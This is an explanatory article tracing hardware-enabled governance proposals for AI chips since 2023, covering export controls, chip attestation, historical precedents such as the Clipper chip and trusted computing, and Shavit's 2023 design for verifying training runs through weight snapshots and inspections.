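# The development of hardware-enabled governance proposals for AI chips since 2023

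## Background on AI chips, export controls and chip security

Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are features of a computer chip, or of the hardware attached to it, that help verify or enforce rules about the chip's use. Since 2023, researchers and legislators have proposed adding them to AI chips, the specialised data-centre processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Some would produce proof of where a chip is or what it has been computing, while others would let a government or manufacturer slow the chip down or switch it off. This line of work began with a 2023 design for checking compliance with agreements to limit large AI training. By December 2026, when leaders of the US Congress agreed to attach a chip-tracking bill to the annual defence act, lawmakers mainly wanted such mechanisms to enforce export controls, the rules on which goods may leave the country and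 who may receive them.

### Training compute and the chips that supply it

A large language model learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it gets better at predicting the next word of a text. This takes an enormous number of simple operations, mostly additions and multiplications. Researchers call the total number of operations used to train a model its training compute. OpenAI's GPT-1 took about 1.8 × 10^19 operations in 2018, according to *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026). GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, took nearly 10^27.

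No single chip can do that much work in a useful time. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that peak rate, which no real training run sustains, one H100 would need about 16,000 years to perform 10^27 operations, and 100,000 of them would need about two months. Developers therefore split the work across many chips. The chips exchange intermediate results throughout the run, so the speed of the connections between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) at a site in Texas for GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

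Anyone who knows how many chips a developer used, and for how long, can also estimate the size of the training run. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 25,000 of them could perform about 6.4 × 10^25 in 95 days at their peak rate. If the run took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, as estimated, the chips averaged about a third of that rate, which is plausible for a run of that size.

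Developers often disclose neither number. In such cases Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates training compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is small enough for tracking trends but much too large for enforcing a limit, which is one reason to want evidence from the chips themselves.

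Very few firms can make AI chips. A chip combines advanced logic circuits, which do the computing, with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data, and specialised packaging joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic. TSMC also does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). The leading US designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

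This concentration makes it plausible to govern AI through hardware. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that a small number of allied countries could ensure that all cutting-edge AI chips carry the necessary mechanisms. This holds only while those countries dominate the supply. China's Huawei also sells AI chips in large quantities, and a US rule about what Nvidia must build into its chips would not apply to Huawei's.

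### The export controls of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China and Macau. BIS wanted to slow China's military modernisation and its development of surveillance technology. The rule created control number 3A090, an entry in the US list of controlled goods that defines the restricted chips by their performance.

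The 2022 version of the entry covered chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips faster than a set limit. Nvidia responded by designing chips for the Chinese market that stayed under the data-exchange limit and so were legal to export. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, BIS concluded that these chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones.

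A year later the agency rewrote the entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the data-exchange test and relied on two numbers:

- *Total processing performance* is, roughly, the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. For an H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.
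- *Performance density* is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. It serves as a rough measure of how modern the chip is.

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needed a regular licence if its total processing performance was at least 4,800, or if it was at least 1,600 and the chip's performance density was at least 5.92. CSET interprets the lower threshold as a response to officials' fear that Chinese companies would buy weaker chips in larger numbers. It also says the density test spared old data-centre chips that nobody had wanted to control. Somewhat weaker data-centre chips and the fastest gaming chips went into a less restricted category, with an expedited procedure for exports to China.

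BIS also extended the controls to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and began to look at where a buyer's parent company had its headquarters. CSET worked out what this meant for an H100 as the rules stood in late 2023:

- For a shipment to China, BIS would probably refuse a licence.
- For a shipment to a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba in Saudi Arabia, it would probably refuse as well.
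- For a shipment to a subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud in Saudi Arabia, it would probably approve.
- For a shipment to a subsidiary of the Chinese company Tencent in Germany, it would decide case by case.

Each of these decisions depends on what the exporter knows and declares before the chip leaves. The legal restrictions still apply after export, so a buyer in Saudi Arabia also needs a licence to resell an H100 to China. But the licence gives BIS no way to detect a resale, so the agency has to learn of it from a seller, an informant or an investigator. A firm is liable if it knows of a violation or knows that one is likely, so much of the enforcement consists of sellers questioning their customers. Smugglers were already getting AI chips into China when CNAS published its report in January 2024.

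Foreign users can also use chips remotely. CSET pointed out that under the late-2023 rules, a Chinese company could still rent time on advanced chips from an American cloud provider. Renting is normal in the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their computing capacity from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Even an accurate register of who owns each chip would therefore not show who is training what on it. Hardware mechanisms appealed to some officials as a way to fill these gaps, and BIS requested public comment on the idea in the 2023 rule.

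### How a chip establishes trust

Much of the necessary technology already exists for other purposes. CNAS notes, for example, that iPhone hardware blocks unauthorised apps and that Google remotely checks whether the chips in its data centres have been compromised. The chain of trust in such designs usually starts in the factory.

The manufacturer gives each chip a secret number, called a private key, often by permanently setting tiny fuses in the silicon. The chip's circuits can use the key but offer no way to read it out. A matching public key, which anyone may see, goes into a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches that this key belongs to a genuine chip. Only the private key can produce a valid digital signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature.

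When the chip powers on, it runs a small piece of code that nobody can change after manufacture. This code loads the firmware, the low-level software that controls how the hardware starts and operates, and checks that the manufacturer has signed it. If the signature is wrong, the chip does not start. This process, called secure boot, stops owners from installing their own firmware that, for instance, leaves out a limit on use. An old version of the firmware may be signed by the manufacturer but have a known security hole, so a careful design also blocks versions below a certain number.

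During start-up, the chip also calculates a fingerprint of its firmware, a short number that changes completely if even one character of the firmware changes. In practice, nobody can write different firmware that has the same fingerprint. In remote attestation, the chip signs this fingerprint and sends it to someone far away.

Suppose a regulator wants to check a chip in a foreign data centre, and the approved firmware has the fingerprint A91C. (Real fingerprints are far longer.)

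1. The regulator picks a random number, say 48213, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip puts the number together with its own fingerprint, "48213, A91C", signs the pair with its private key, and returns the signed pair with its certificate.
3. The regulator checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate, and then uses the public key in the certificate to check the chip's signature on the pair.
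4. The regulator confirms that 48213 is the number it just sent and that A91C is the approved fingerprint.

The random number stops the owner from recording a good answer and replaying it later, because the recording would contain an old number. If the owner managed to get altered firmware past secure boot, the fingerprint would be different, say 07FE, and changing it to A91C would invalidate the signature.

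A successful check proves that something holding this private key signed the pair after the regulator sent the number. If the key has never left the chip and the start-up code works as intended, the check also proves that a genuine chip started with approved firmware. It does not show where the chip is, because the owner can forward the messages to a chip on another continent. It also does not show what the chip has been computing, unless the firmware keeps a record and adds it to the signed message. It cannot rule out that an attacker exploited a flaw in the approved firmware after start-up, and it does not cover chips unknown to the regulator. Anyone who extracts the private key can use an ordinary laptop to produce valid answers in the chip's name.

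A trusted execution environment (TEE) extends protection beyond startup to the programs that run afterward. It is an area of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner cannot read, or change without detection. A program inside a TEE could count the operations in a training run and report a signed total while keeping the model and its training data private. Cloud customers already use TEEs to keep their data secret from the cloud provider.

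Governance would require far stronger security from this technology than most commercial uses do. CNAS warns that commercial versions typically lack defences against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A company or state that wants to break a rule about its own chips is such an attacker, and it can keep the chips in its own laboratory for years. Engineers have two broad responses. Tamper-evident hardware keeps a lasting trace of physical interference, which helps only if an inspector eventually checks it. Tamper-proof hardware stops working when someone interferes with it, which reduces the need for inspections, but it is harder to build.

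### Evidence, restriction and the two purposes

Attestation only produces evidence, so people still have to decide what to do if a chip fails the check or its owner refuses to take part. An operating licence restricts use directly. It is a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and a security module on the chip stops or slows the chip when the key expires. CNAS compares it to the product keys that unlock commercial software. Because the restriction takes effect without an inspector or a court, a clerical error at the licensing office or an attacker who gained control of the licensing system could shut down a law-abiding data centre.

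A mechanism's purpose matters as much as its function. In treaty verification, states use technical checks to confirm that others are keeping an agreement on AI. If two rival powers agreed not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations, each would need to know what the other's chips had been computing, and its own chips would have to pass the same checks. Both would have some reason to cooperate, because each would want the other to believe that it was complying. They might let inspectors in, in which case tamper-evident hardware could be enough. But neither would expose its models or military work, or accept a device that the other could use to spy on it or turn off its data centres.

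Export-control enforcement means preventing or detecting the movement of controlled chips to forbidden places or users. One government writes the rule, and it mainly needs to know where a chip is and who has it. Smugglers have no reason to report this honestly and will not invite inspectors, so either the hardware has to resist tampering on its own, or the government has to treat a chip's failure to report as a warning. But the government needs no agreement with the country where the chip ends up. It can impose the requirement on the manufacturer before the sale, which is politically much easier than negotiating a treaty.

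Private keys, secure boot and attestation can serve either treaty verification or export-control enforcement, so a design meant for one can often be adapted to the other. The main change in HEM proposals between 2023 and 2026 was a shift in emphasis from treaty verification towards export-control enforcement. Both purposes were already present in January 2024, when CNAS described export enforcement as an especially promising near-term use and listed international agreements among the later ones.

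## Earlier attempts to build rules into hardware, before 2023

For about sixty years, governments and companies have tried to build devices that enforce rules against whoever holds them, including nuclear weapons, telephones, personal computers, games consoles and graphics cards. Writers on AI chips cite several of these attempts, some as evidence that hardware-enabled mechanisms can work and others as warnings. From 2018, a handful of researchers also began to argue that computing power was a good means of governing AI, though they said little about what the chips themselves should do. In 2023, proposals for AI chips began to combine these two lines of work.

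An earlier case is relevant to AI chips mainly if the device's owner was trying to bypass its restrictions, because a governance mechanism has to withstand tampering by the chip's owner.

### Permissive action links

By about 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons on allied aircraft in Europe. American inspectors found one of these planes armed and ready to take off from a German runway, with a German pilot in the cockpit and a single 18-year-old American sentry beside it. When they asked the sentry how he would stop an unauthorised take-off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

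A permissive action link (PAL) is a better answer to the same problem. It is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon, and the US government keeps the code until it orders the weapon's use. The earliest PALs were three-digit combination locks. Later ones take codes of up to 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Engineers at the Livermore laboratory decided in 1961 to work on a weapon that would ruin itself if anyone interfered with the lock, because a thief would wire around even an indestructible lock. The weapon would then have to go back to the factory before it could explode. By 1964 they had shown that this was feasible.

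PALs are still in use, but they spread slowly. The armed forces resisted them at first, then accepted them, partly because they could disperse locked weapons more widely in a crisis. As late as 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO members, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the smaller weapons stationed abroad still had no PAL. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the unlock code at missile silos inside the United States had for years been 00000000, which the Air Force denies.

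*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent for requiring several parties to consent before a large training run can start. PALs also support one part of the engineering case for building rules into chips, that a device can fail safely even if it is possible to break into. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests a similar approach for AI chips, using an enclosure that detects tampering and erases the key the chip needs to start.

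The comparison is weaker in almost every other respect. The US government owned the weapons, guarded them and wanted the locks to work. A smuggler who buys an AI chip can take it apart in private, and can buy another if the first attempt destroys it. A stored weapon generates little heat, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so any enclosure has to let the heat out without letting a probe in. False alarms also matter more for chips. If each enclosure wrongly disabled its chip once in a hundred years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose nearly three a day.

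### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed it so that the public could have strong encryption that the police could still open with a warrant. It worked as follows:

1. Two telephones agreed on a fresh 80-bit key for the call.
2. Each chip encrypted that key with its own permanent key. It added its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, encrypted the whole package with another key common to all Clipper chips, and sent it along with the call.
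3. The chip at the other end refused to decrypt the call unless the package had a correct checksum.
4. Police with a warrant could open the package, read the serial number and ask two government agencies for that chip's permanent key. Each agency held half of it, so neither could open a call alone.

Cryptographers call this arrangement key escrow. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around it. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a package of random numbers had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing the check. A user could generate random packages and test them on their own chip until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average with Blaze's equipment. That was too slow for a telephone call but fast enough for e-mail. The receiving chip then accepted the fake package and the encryption worked normally, but the police could not use the package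 to read the messages.

The flaw embarrassed the government, but it probably would not have ended the project by itself, since the NSA could have lengthened the checksum. The larger problem was that few people wanted the product. Civil liberties groups objected to the government holding users' keys, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone that the US government could listen to. Other encryption was available, some of it free. The government had given up on Clipper by 1996.

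CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) treats Clipper as an example to avoid because it had a built-in back door, and argues that a well-designed mechanism does not need one. The distinction is fair with respect to privacy, since a chip that signs a statement about its firmware does not give anyone a key to its owner's data. An operating licence is closer to Clipper, because someone outside the data centre holds secrets that affect every chip. Splitting those secrets between agencies, as Clipper did, would make them harder to steal.

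Blaze's attack is a separate warning, and it may be the more useful one for enforcement. It showed that users could keep the benefit of the chip and avoid its rule by exploiting the one place where the designers had used too few bits. They needed no laboratory and did not have to damage the hardware.

### Trusted computing

In 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance to put a standard security chip into personal computers. The result was the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which can give evidence about the software a computer has started. As each piece of software loads, the computer calculates its fingerprint *m* and sends it to the TPM. The TPM combines it with the value already in a protected register:

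new value = H(old value, *m*)

H is also a fingerprint function, so the final value depends on every piece of software and the order in which the pieces loaded. Software that loads later therefore cannot set the register back to an approved value. The TPM can sign the register's final value for a remote party. It can also lock away a key, such as the one that decrypts the hard disk, and release it only when the register holds the expected value.

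The manufacturer installs the TPM's root key, and the computer's owner can usually switch the TPM off. But whoever checks the signed value decides which software is acceptable, and that power was controversial. Critics such as Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, feared that film studios or Microsoft would refuse to deal with any computer running software they had not approved. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called trusted computing "treacherous computing".

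In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise called owner override. The owner, sitting at the machine, could tell the TPM to sign a false statement about the software. The TPM would still reveal secret changes by an intruder, but no outside company could use it to control the owner. The industry did not adopt the idea because a statement that the owner can falsify cannot convince anyone else.

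Owner override is the central issue in the dispute over AI chips. It would remove most of what made trusted computing objectionable, but it would also make attestation worthless to an export-control agency or a treaty partner. Anyone who wants chips to report on their owners therefore has to defend the position that Anderson and Stallman opposed, and argue that the purpose is good enough and the reporting narrow enough to justify it.

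TPMs became common. Microsoft scaled back its more ambitious plans in the mid-2000s and used the chip mainly for disk encryption, and since 2021 Windows 11 has officially required one. CNAS points out that many multiplayer games now use TPMs to catch cheats, so attestation does work against some owners. In 2010, however, the chip expert Christopher Tarnovsky extracted the secrets from a widely used TPM after about six months of work with acid, needles and a microscope. Cheating at a game is worth little, but a state that wanted thousands of smuggled AI chips could easily pay for such an attack.

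### Locked devices and paid features

The iPhone uses secure boot, and Apple holds the signing key. CNAS treats the iPhone's separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, as its main example of a well-implemented mechanism. Rohlf, a security engineer who reviewed the AI chip proposals, agrees that it has largely held up in recent years, but objects that someone trying to defeat an export control would spend far more than someone who wants to install unapproved apps (Rohlf 2024).

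Other parts of the iPhone have been less secure. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the start-up code of every model from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. Apple could not repair the flaw because it had made that code impossible to change, to stop attackers from altering it. Attackers still needed to have the phone in hand, and the flaw did not by itself expose the owner's encrypted data. The need for physical access would not protect an AI chip from its owner, who always has the chip in hand.

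Rohlf compares the AI chip proposals to digital rights management, the technology that companies use to stop customers copying films and games. Games consoles show how badly that can go. Sony's PlayStation 3 ran only software with Sony's signature. Each signature uses the private key *d*, a fingerprint *h* of the software, and a secret number *k* that must be different every time. Leaving out some details of the arithmetic, the signature consists of a number *r*, which depends only on *k*, and a number *s*:

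s = (h + r·d) / k

Sony used the same *k* every time. Anyone with two signatures could therefore subtract one equation from the other and solve for *k*, and then for the private key:

k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

d = (s₁·k − h₁) / r

A group of hackers demonstrated this in December 2010. Nobody had to extract anything from the silicon, and the answer worked on every console.

These earlier attacks can be judged by a test that Rohlf proposes for AI chips. If an attack costs F to develop and c for each chip, defeating N chips costs F + cN. When each chip has its own key and an attacker must extract it with custom equipment, c is high, and smuggling a large cluster becomes expensive. When a single software flaw affects every chip, c is close to zero, and a government attacker can afford almost any F. The PlayStation failed this test completely. The TPM that Tarnovsky attacked did better, since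 every further chip needed its own delicate work.

Companies have also used hardware locks to charge for features. In 2010 Intel sold a cheap processor, the Pentium G6951, with some features disabled and offered a $50 code to enable them. Many customers resented paying to unlock something they had already bought. Intel dropped the scheme in 2011 and launched a similar one for server processors in 2023. Rohlf mentions Intel's products as forerunners of licensed AI chips, and CNAS notes that some firms already sell hardware with operating licences. These cases show that a manufacturer can control a chip's functions after the sale. They are weak evidence about security, because a Pentium buyer stood to gain only $50 by cheating and had a working processor even without the code.

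### Nvidia's mining limiter

The closest precedent involves Nvidia, as today's proposals do, and much the same kind of chip. In early 2021 gamers could hardly buy a graphics card, because people were using them to earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by "mining", which consists of repeating a fixed calculation as fast as possible. In February Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that recognised this calculation and roughly halved its speed, but did not affect games. Nvidia also began selling separate cards for miners.

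Nvidia controlled the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software a computer uses to run the card), and said that the three checked one another so that nobody could simply remove the limiter. Within weeks, Nvidia mistakenly released a test version of the driver without the limiter. It withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating. In May the company extended the limiter to more cards. By August 2021 one mining program had restored limited cards to about 70% of their full mining speed, and in May 2022 another restored full speed. Four months later Ethereum stopped using mining, which made the limiter pointless, and Nvidia dropped it.

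Hobbyists and small software firms took about 15 months to defeat the Ethereum mining limiter. Mining was easier for a chip to recognise than AI training, because it was one published calculation with a distinctive pattern of memory use, while AI training takes many forms and developers change them constantly. Miners could also test each workaround on their own cards and see at once whether it worked. Owners of AI chips could do the same with any rule that depends on the chip recognising a forbidden computation.

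However, Nvidia had no way to make customers install updates, which an operating licence could require. The limiter was a commercial convenience, and Nvidia presumably spent no more on it than that justified. It is also weak evidence about location checks, which do not require the chip to detect what its owner is computing. O'Gara and colleagues argue that chip companies might want stronger mechanisms for their own reasons, for example to stop customers using cheap gaming cards in data centres against Nvidia's terms. The limiter is evidence that this commercial motive exists, but it is poor evidence that a firmware limit will hold.

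### Computing power as a place to govern AI

The builders of these devices were not thinking about AI policy, and early writers on AI policy paid little attention to hardware. A 2016 White House report on AI mentioned more powerful computers only in passing, as one of three causes of recent progress. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) argued that this overlooked hardware as "one tangible point of control". Hwang pointed out that a modest number of companies in a few countries design and make the chips, so governments can watch and influence chip production far more easily than they can control software or data, which anyone can copy.

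At the time, most work on AI governance consisted of principles and ethical codes. Hwang expected these to become harder to enforce as more people became able to use AI. The hardware tools Hwang listed were export controls and trade policy, support for domestic chipmaking, and regulations or standards that favour particular chip designs. Export controls were therefore part of this literature from the start, well before anyone proposed a chip that could report its own location.

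Hwang also recognized that the argument could fail if new methods let AI learn from fewer examples, or apply what it had learned on one task to another, and so need less computing. Restrictions on chips would give researchers a reason to look for such methods. So far the largest training runs have kept growing, which supports Hwang's argument. But the objection still applies to any rule with a fixed threshold, because better methods let a developer get the same abilities from a smaller run.

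*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, examined how AI developers could make claims that outsiders can check. Secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), seemed useful for this, but in 2020 they existed only on general-purpose processors, not on the specialised chips that did most of the serious AI work. The report recommended that industry and universities develop security features for AI chips, such as a guarantee that a model would never leave a particular chip, which it considered especially promising.

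The slowdown already looked tolerable in small tests. In one experiment that the report cites, a small image-recognition network took 12.9 minutes for each pass through its training data inside a secure enclave, about 5% longer than the 12.3 minutes it took outside. Its final accuracy was 90.8% inside and 92.4% outside. The report's greater concern was development costs, since designers would have to invest in security again for every new generation of chips. This proved too pessimistic, at least for the market leader, Nvidia. Rohlf notes that by 2024 it was offering this kind of protection on its AI chips.

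The report also called for better accounting of computing power. Developers had no common way to measure it, partly because an operation on 32-bit numbers takes more of a chip's resources than one on 8-bit numbers. With a common measure, an auditor could compare the computing an organisation had available with the computing it reported for a project, and ask how the rest was used. Later schemes for verifying training runs rely on the same basic logic. However, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed a voluntary trial at one or more laboratories, and expressly did not call for comprehensive reporting everywhere. It assumed that developers would be trying to show that their claims were true, and largely left out the much harder case of a developer trying to pass off a false claim.

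### Lessons from nuclear inspections

States that sign arms-control treaties have exactly this problem, and they have decades of experience with it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, went through the record to see whether it gave grounds for hope about AI. The study distinguishes three kinds of agreement:

- *Non-proliferation treaties*, under which nearly all states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the accounts on site.
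- *Arms limits between Washington and Moscow*, which the two sides checked with satellites and, under some treaties, by inspecting each other's bases.
- *Test bans*, which a network of about 300 sensor stations monitors for the traces of an explosion.

In each category, Baker found no known major failure by the strongest system in wide use, although weaker earlier systems had failed. Under the IAEA's original agreements, inspectors concentrated on the facilities states had declared, and they missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next door to sites inspectors were visiting. The world learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. States then agreed on much stronger inspection powers.

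The clean record is limited evidence that the strongest systems work. Baker counts only a few known attempts at serious cheating against them, but a violation that stayed secret would not appear in the count, and the stronger IAEA agreements date only from the late 1990s. The earlier failures are more instructive. Negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret facilities, and that most states could not build a complete fuel cycle alone. In Iraq's case, the agencies did not find the programme in time.

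A data centre full of undeclared chips is the counterpart of a secret enrichment plant. A mechanism inside a declared chip cannot reveal undeclared ones, however good it is. Baker therefore sketches a layered inspection system that would look for chips on their way to undeclared sites, undeclared sites already running, and tampering with chips at known sites.

In the main argument, Baker addresses the political objections states would raise to AI verification, which are that it threatens their secrets, costs money and lacks precedent. For each, Baker finds a nuclear treaty that overcame an objection at least as serious. Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, which is surely more sensitive than the location of a data centre. The IAEA has handled confidential industrial information since 1970 without a substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure. Rough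 calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. Baker recommends developing ways to check chips that protect their users' secrets at an acceptable cost, and setting up a limited inspection system early, with powers that governments can expand quickly after a scare.

States arguably accepted such intrusive checks because they feared nuclear war. Baker concedes that they gave AI a much lower priority in 2023 and would probably tolerate less intrusion. The nuclear record shows that rivals can agree to intrusive checks when they want an agreement badly enough, but not how to make them want one. It is even less useful to an export-control agency, because smugglers will not agree to be checked.

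Chips are also harder to inspect than uranium, because a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has not. To tell them apart, Baker relied on a design from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), published at about the same time, in which the chip's own firmware keeps evidence of what the chip has trained.

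## The 2023 design for verifying training runs

Shavit, a researcher at Harvard University, published this design in March 2023 in the paper "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" The design would let a government confirm that nobody had used a large number of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. These could be domestic rules for companies or the terms of a treaty between states. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022 with about 5.8 × 10^23 operations.

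A government that cannot tell useful training from training for criminal purposes may restrict the chips themselves. Shavit thought this partly explained the US export controls of October 2022, and suggested that the US might be able to reverse some restrictions if it could agree with China on acceptable uses and verify compliance. Shavit's design, which began this line of work, was therefore partly an alternative to export controls.

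The AI developer is the "prover", which wants to show that it followed the rules, and the "verifier" checks whether it did. Shavit assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for someone who will cheat only if they can avoid detection. The verifier therefore needs only a high enough chance of detecting cheating, and it can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. This is a reasonable model of a company with a reputation to protect or a state that wants to preserve a treaty, but a poor model of a smuggler.

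The rules could cover the total computing used in a run, the content of the training data (such as code for cyberattacks), the training methods, or the finished model's scores on agreed tests. To check compliance, firmware on each chip would occasionally save traces of what the chip was computing, developers would keep records that explain the traces, and governments would keep a register of every chip.

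### Snapshots of the weights

The numbers that a model adjusts during training are its weights. A large model has too many of them for one chip, so each chip holds a portion, which changes at every training step. A copy of that portion therefore captures one moment of one particular run. Shavit's firmware would work as follows:

1. At a random moment, on average once every ten days in the paper's calculations, the firmware briefly pauses the chip.
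2. It copies the chip's portion of the weights to ordinary storage that the developer controls.
3. It calculates a fingerprint of the copy and saves it in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
4. Later, the verifier asks the developer for the copy and checks it against the fingerprint.

The developer cannot substitute a different copy, because it would not match the snapshot. Snapshots have to happen at random times, or the developer could load harmless weights just before each one. They also have to be rare, because the chips in a training run work in step and pausing one can hold up all the others.

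Different training programs keep the weights in different parts of memory, so the firmware would also log the program's code to let the verifier work out what the firmware had copied. A harder problem is that the same chips run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for a chip to recognise AI training. Until someone found a way, some chips would need an exemption. This would leave a large gap, because the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer let the verifier monitor.

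Secure boot and remote attestation would make it hard to install firmware that skips the snapshots. But Shavit accepted the common view among hardware specialists that an owner with unlimited physical access can eventually defeat both. Inspectors would therefore examine a random sample of chips in person. They would confirm each chip's serial number, read its stored fingerprints and look for damage from tampering. An owner who did not want inspectors in the building could send the chips to a neutral site instead.

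### Keeping track of every chip

Random inspections are useful only if the chips are sampled from a complete list. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of the necessary generation. Shavit proposed that an international consortium monitor their production lines and track the silicon through cutting and packaging. The last known holder would be responsible for anything that went missing. A directory would list each finished chip's number and its owner's name. Owners would report sales and breakages, and the random inspections would show whether the directory was accurate.

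Shavit described the directory as a natural extension of the tracking that companies already did to comply with export controls. An export-control agency could use the directory without the snapshots or the training records.

The verifier must also trust the chips, which is difficult if they come from a rival country. A chipmaker could help its government by building in a hidden way to turn off the logging. Shavit recommended open-source designs for the circuit that begins secure boot, so that anyone could look for back doors. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had already agreed to adopt one such design, called Caliptra. Publishing a design would help, but it would not prove that the factory had followed it.

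### How many chips to inspect

If a tenth of a developer's chips took part in a forbidden run, and half of those hold a snapshot of it, a randomly chosen chip has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% chance of exposing the run. The chance that *s* inspections all miss it is 0.95^s, which first falls below 5% when *s* is 59. About 59 inspections therefore give a 95% chance of finding at least one chip with a snapshot, whether the developer owns ten thousand chips or a million.

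To generalise this, let the forbidden run take H operations over T days. If each chip performs *a* operations a day, the run needs at least H/(aT) chips out of the developer's total of C. If a chip saves *f* snapshots a day on average, the chance that it saves at least one during an inspection period of T_m days is 1 − e^(−f·T_m). To find the run with probability *p*, the verifier must inspect this many chips in each period:

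s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC) · (1 − e^(−f·T_m))) × T_m / T

The last factor lowers the number for long runs, because they are exposed to several rounds of inspection.

A snapshot from before the run reached its limit proves nothing, since the developer might have stopped there. The formula therefore applies to runs of at least twice H, and a verifier who wants to catch smaller violations has to set H lower. Shavit calculated the inspections needed each year for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, if every chip was an H100:

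| Size of run (operations) | Comparable model | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 | GPT-3 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.56 × 10^24 | PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | a projected larger Chinchilla | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | a projected Chinchilla with a trillion weights | 60 | 6,020 |

With these settings, the number of inspections a year is about 2.4 times the number of forbidden-size runs that all the chips together could complete in a year. Enforcing a high limit therefore takes few inspections, but the number rises quickly as the limit is lowered.

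A developer hiding a training run gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Each round of inspections is less likely to include one of those chips, but there are more rounds, so the chance of detection falls by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely, because the same number of snapshots is spread over more chips. Pooling chips from several companies is a better way to cheat, since each company then contributes only a small share. Inspectors can counter this by sampling all the companies' chips as one group, but that takes many more inspections.

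Shavit also estimated how many inspectors this would take worldwide, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 operations would take some 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The weakest assumption is the rate of 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day. That rate seems plausible for reading serial numbers and stored fingerprints at a central site, but looking for expert tampering inside a chip could take much longer.

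### Checking where a snapshot came from

Once the inspectors have a snapshot, the verifier has to find out which training run produced it. The developer must therefore keep a training transcript for each run. It contains the settings, the training data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Repeating the whole run to test the transcript would take as much computation as the original run.

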